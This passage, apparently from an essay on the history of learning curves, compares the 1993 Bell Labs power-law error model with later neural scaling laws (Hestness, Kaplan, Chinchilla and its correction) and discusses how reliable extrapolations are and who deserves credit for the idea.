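
error = *a* + (*E*₀ − *a*)*m*/(*m* + *l*^α)

where *E*₀ is the error with no training data and *m* is a constant. When *l* is large, *m* in the denominator hardly matters and the formula becomes an ordinary power law with an asymptotic error. Its success is therefore no evidence against the 1993 model for large training sets. It suggests that a formula also has to describe the bend at small sizes if the fit includes them. The other successful formula is a stretched exponential, in which the excess shrinks as the exponential of a power of *l*, so it has no power-law tail. The database doesn't settle how learning curves end.

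Formulas of both kinds assume that error falls steadily and that each further example helps less than the one before. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) tested this assumption on 265 datasets, with four times as many training set sizes on each curve. About 14% of the curves violated it by a statistically significant amount. On some curves, error rose to a peak before falling again. On others, it rose and did not fall again, or dropped suddenly after a long flat stretch. In *Learning Curves Database 1.1*, the data release of October 2025, the same researchers added several newer classifiers and found a share of about 15%.

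The share was 1.5% for decision trees, 17% for ridge classifiers and 28% for multilayer neural networks. A ridge classifier is a linear classifier trained on squared error with a penalty on large weights. It closely resembles the linear classifiers of the 1993 experiments, which also used a small, fully connected multilayer network. The orderly curves that Cortes and colleagues reported may thus have been partly luck. But the database contains tables of data instead of images, and its curves start at only 16 examples, so some of the irregularities may occur at sizes that the 1993 method would leave out.

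Yan and colleagues confirmed that formulas fit irregular curves significantly worse. They also cite earlier research in which extrapolation often did no better than picking the classifier that performed best at the largest training-set size measured so far. Cortes and colleagues had called essentially this strategy naive, but a fitted curve can introduce errors that reverse a correct ranking.

Yan and colleagues computed errors on validation and test sets but not on the training examples, so the new database can't be used to test the 1993 method directly or to find out how often the training errors would have led to a better choice.

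## From 2017 to 2026: comparison with neural scaling laws

A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a neural network's error or loss to its amount of training data, number of parameters or training computation. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu reported the first broad set of measurements in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each field they shuffled a large dataset and took a series of subsets, each roughly twice the size of the last, spanning two to three orders of magnitude. For each subset they searched for the network size that did best on separate validation data. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time.

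The errors fell as power laws in all four fields, but much more slowly than at Bell Labs. The exponents were mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, while Cortes and colleagues had expected values between 1/2 and 1. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 1/2, ten times as much with 0.3 (about the value for speech recognition), and about 36,000 times as much with 0.066 (one of the values for predicting the next word).

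Hestness and colleagues could not explain such low exponents and suspected that they come from the structure of each problem. The exponents also depend on the error measure. The same image networks had an exponent of 0.31 when only the first guess counted, 0.49 when any of five guesses could be correct, and 0.35 for log loss.

Their closest experiment to the Bell Labs work used two translation networks of fixed size, with 17 million and 48 million parameters. Each network's error followed the 1993 formula for test error, a power law plus a constant, with exponents of 0.36 and 0.30. When the networks could grow with the data, the curve stayed straight for longer and the exponent was only about 0.13. This last figure isn't directly comparable with the other two, because it comes from a fit without a constant. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the constant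 can easily make a fitted exponent less than half its correct value.

### Formulas for model size and data together

Two years later Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, put data and model size into one formula. Apart from a correction that makes very small networks and datasets start at the error of random guessing, it is

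error = *E* + *A*/*N*^p + *B*/*D*^q

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data and *E* is the error that remains however much both grow. They fitted it to image networks with at most a sixteenth of the full number of parameters and at most an eighth of the training images, then predicted the errors of the larger configurations. The mean relative error was 4.5%, and a similar test on Wikipedia text gave 0.5%. The eightfold step in data is only slightly longer than the sixfold step that Cortes and colleagues took with their linear classifier.

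Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, studied Transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They measured log loss per token, where a token is a word or part of a word. For a large network trained on *D* tokens, they found

loss = (5.4 × 10¹³/*D*)^0.095

so doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%. A similar law for parameters has an exponent of 0.076. A joint formula covers both:

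loss = [(*N*c/*N*)^(0.076/0.103) + *D*c/*D*]^0.103

*N*c and *D*c are fitted constants. For a very large network, the first term approaches zero, which leaves a law for data with a slightly different exponent, 0.103.

None of these formulas has an asymptote above zero. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off in their results, but they knew the loss had to level off eventually because text can't be predicted perfectly. They estimated where this would happen by extending two of their laws until they contradicted each other. Their most efficient use of computation requires so little data that, at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, the law for computation starts to give a lower loss than the law for data allows. The loss at that point is about 1.7, which they suggested might roughly measure how unpredictable the text itself is.

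Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, restored the constant. They trained over 400 language models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the three-term formula above. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of points in a figure. The original constants fitted these points badly. The original and corrected versions are

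original: loss = 1.6934 + 406.4/*N*^0.3392 + 410.7/*D*^0.2849

corrected: loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

The fitting program stopped too early because it averaged the deviations over all runs instead of summing them. The paper also rounded the data exponent too coarsely, to 0.28, which by itself raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected fit implies about 20, which agrees with Hoffmann and colleagues' two other methods and with the training of Chinchilla, their 70-billion-parameter model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that this advice also holds under other changes to the analysis.

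If *N* is fixed, the first two terms add up to a constant and the formula becomes the 1993 one. In the corrected version, the asymptotic loss is 2.17 for a network with 1 billion parameters and 1.90 for one with 70 billion, and it approaches 1.82 as networks grow. Cortes, Jackel and Chiang had looked for the same kind of limit in their telephone data by enlarging a classifier until their estimate of *a* stopped changing.

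The corrected data exponent, 0.37, looks incompatible with Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, but much of the gap comes from the constant. For a very large network, the corrected formula gives losses of 2.88, 2.28 and 2.01 at 1, 10 and 100 billion tokens. On a log-log plot, a straight line through the first two points has a slope of about −0.10, and a line through the last two has a slope of about −0.05. Someone who fitted a pure power law between 1 and 10 billion tokens would therefore get almost exactly the 2020 exponent. (The match is partly luck, since the two groups used different texts.)

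| | Cortes and colleagues, 1993 | Hestness and colleagues, 2017 | Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Training examples | Training data, with the best network size for each subset | Data, parameters and computation | Data and parameters |
| What they measure | Share of wrong answers, in training and test | Error rate or log loss on validation data | Log loss on test text | Log loss on text |
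| Asymptote | From the sum of test and training error | A constant for networks of fixed size only | None | A constant fitted to the losses |
| Data exponent | About 0.6 to 0.9 | Mostly 0.07 to 0.35 | 0.095 | 0.28, corrected to 0.37 |
| Reach | Forecasts over about a sixfold increase in data | Fits over a 100- to 1,000-fold range of data | Fits over about a 1,000-fold range of data | From about 16 billion parameters to 70 billion |
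| Decision | Which classifier to train on the full database | How far to expand data and computation, and which architecture to use | How to divide computation between model size and data | How to divide computation between model size and data |

The last row reflects a shift in the main constraint from data to computation. Bell Labs had a fixed database of 60,000 digits and had to choose a classifier for it. Developers of language models had plenty of text but limited computation. Training takes roughly 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so for a given amount of computation, a larger network must be trained on less text. For a tenfold increase in computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a network about five times larger and only twice as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both about threefold.

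### Whether rankings flip

Cortes and colleagues had warned that the best classifier on a small training set may not be the best on a large one. Hestness and colleagues, however, found that within each field, changing the architecture moved the learning curve up or down but hardly affected its exponent. Language networks with two and four layers, and a third with a quite different design, all had exponents close to 0.066. Two dissimilar speech recognisers both had exponents of about 0.30. Power-law curves with the same exponent are parallel on a log-log plot, so they never cross. Hestness and colleagues concluded that developers could compare architectures on small datasets, provided these are large enough for the power law to hold. This is close to the strategy that Cortes and colleagues called naive in 1993.

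Much of the conflict arises because a 1993 curve follows one classifier, while most of the 2017 curves use the best network size for each amount of data. The 2017 rankings did change among networks of fixed size. The best size for a two-layer language network grew as roughly the 0.69 power of the data, so the best size on a small subset does worse than a larger one when there is enough data. A speech network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860 hours.

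The evidence for a shared exponent also comes from only two or three architectures per field. Rosenfeld and colleagues still cautioned that rankings at small scale might not hold at large scale, and suggested comparing fitted scaling curves instead, much as Cortes and colleagues had.

In the formulas of 2020 and 2022, a larger network has a lower loss at every amount of data, so the loss curves of networks of different sizes never cross as data grows. (Kaplan and colleagues stopped training when test loss stopped falling, which limits the harm from excess capacity.) The curves can cross when loss is plotted against computation. With 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a network with 1 billion parameters can train on 50 billion tokens and reaches a loss of 2.43 in the corrected formula, while one with 10 billion parameters can train on only 5 billion tokens and reaches 2.57. With ten times as much computation,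 the larger network does better, reaching 2.23 compared with 2.28 for the smaller one. A developer who picks a network size from trials that use little computation can therefore make the mistake that the 1993 paper describes.

### Where the 1993 procedure breaks

None of these later studies used training error to find the asymptote, and the method would not work for many modern networks. If a network memorises its training set at every size, its training error is zero, so the sum and difference of the test and training errors both equal the test error. The sum then falls as the training set grows, when it should stay constant. Hestness and colleagues deliberately moved towards this extreme by removing constraints such as weight decay and looking for networks just large enough to overfit each subset.

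The opposite problem arises when a language model sees each piece of text only once. Training programs normally record the loss on a batch of text before the model has learned from it, so the training loss is in effect a test loss. The difference between the two is close to zero and mostly noise, so a line fitted to its logarithm means little. The sum is about twice the test loss and falls with it. Both losses lie above the asymptote, because a single pass stops well short of the weights that best fit the sample.

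Kaplan and colleagues' networks were near this case even though they reused their text. A standard run processed about 131 billion tokens from a dataset of 22 billion, almost six passes, yet only the largest networks showed possible overfitting. On smaller subsets a gap opened between test and training loss, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that this gap significantly overestimates the harm done by having too little data. The 1993 model implies this too, since with symmetric errors the gap is twice the test error's excess over *a*.

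### How reliable the extrapolations are

Without useful training errors, the constant has to be estimated from test losses alone, which the 1993 method was meant to avoid. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) measured how much the fitted curves can then vary. They fitted the three-term formula, with its five adjustable constants, to four published sets of training runs. They then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure, and extended all of these curves to 300 times the largest training computation. The curves gave different estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss, by a factor of 14 in one set of runs and up to 146 in another.

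Some of this spread came from poor fitting, because the standard procedure gave fitting losses between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting doesn't remove the problem. On artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits within 1% of the optimum that implied amounts of computation differing 75-fold. Such large factors in computation correspond to much smaller differences in loss, because the curves are so flat. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05 for computation, a 1% difference in loss corresponds to a 22% difference in computation.

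Errors in the fit matter more the further the curve is extrapolated. An error of 0.02 in the exponent, about the standard error in Besiroglu and colleagues' fit, changes the predicted excess over the asymptote by 3% for a fivefold extrapolation and by 12% for a 300-fold one. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that an error in the constant is tied to errors in the amplitude and slope, so the uncertainties can't be treated separately. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) shows that the effect of an error in one measured loss on the forecast depends on how far that measurement is from the middle of the measured scales and on how far the curve is extrapolated. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reanalyzes Hoffmann and colleagues' runs and finds that the three-term formula described the whole set well, but its predictions for held-out runs got worse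 as the gap in computation between those runs and the fitted ones widened.

Some developers nevertheless extrapolate this far. *About Delphi*, the Marin Community's model card (published description) for a language model in its Delphi series, refers to a 2026 report by Will Held and the Marin Community, *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. If the factor refers to computation, and data grows as the square root of computation, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, this is about a 17-fold step in data, compared with about a fivefold step in the LeNet forecast.

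Mlodozeniec and Frei examined four sets of runs. One came from Held and colleagues (2026) and was apparently Delphi's, since Held is the first author of the project's report. If so, the runs behind this extrapolation can also be fitted in other ways, with estimates of computation that differ at least 14-fold. Even an accurate forecast would show only that the project's procedure worked in this case, not that the data ruled out other answers.

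A forecast of loss is also a weaker guide to usefulness than a forecast of misread digits. The model card for another Delphi run, *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, reports that the project's "hard metrics" stay near chance below about 10²¹ operations, even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. That run used only about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a scale at which such metrics show almost no trend to extrapolate. Bell Labs could extrapolate the error rate itself because even its small training sets produced classifiers far better than guessing.

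### Priority, influence and credit

Cortes and colleagues made and checked their LeNet forecast 24 years before the Baidu study, but they did not include model size in their formula or ask how to divide a compute budget.

There is much less evidence that the 1994 paper influenced the later work. Hestness et al., Rosenfeld et al. and Kaplan et al. do not cite it. The earliest experiments on dataset size that any of them credit are from 2001, when Banko and Brill used up to a billion words of text to train programs to choose between easily confused words. Kaplan et al. also cite Goodman's 2001 work on language modelling.

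The Baidu group knew the older theory. They cite Seung and colleagues' 1992 paper on statistical mechanics, which is one of only two references in the 1993 paper, along with Amari and Murata's work. The two groups therefore started from some of the same theory, and the later one apparently arrived at the experiment independently. Indirect influence is possible, because LeCun and colleagues' widely read 1998 paper repeated the power law for the gap between test and training error, but none of the three later papers cites it either.

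Some later writers credit Bell Labs. Viering and Loog discuss the 1993 paper in their review of learning curves, and a Hugging Face post by the user mmhamdy includes it in the history of scaling laws. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) cites the Bell Labs and Baidu papers together as works that "discovered and (rediscovered)" power-law scaling with data, and the reference lists are consistent with that description. Wikipedia's article on neural scaling laws, however, starts the history in 2017.
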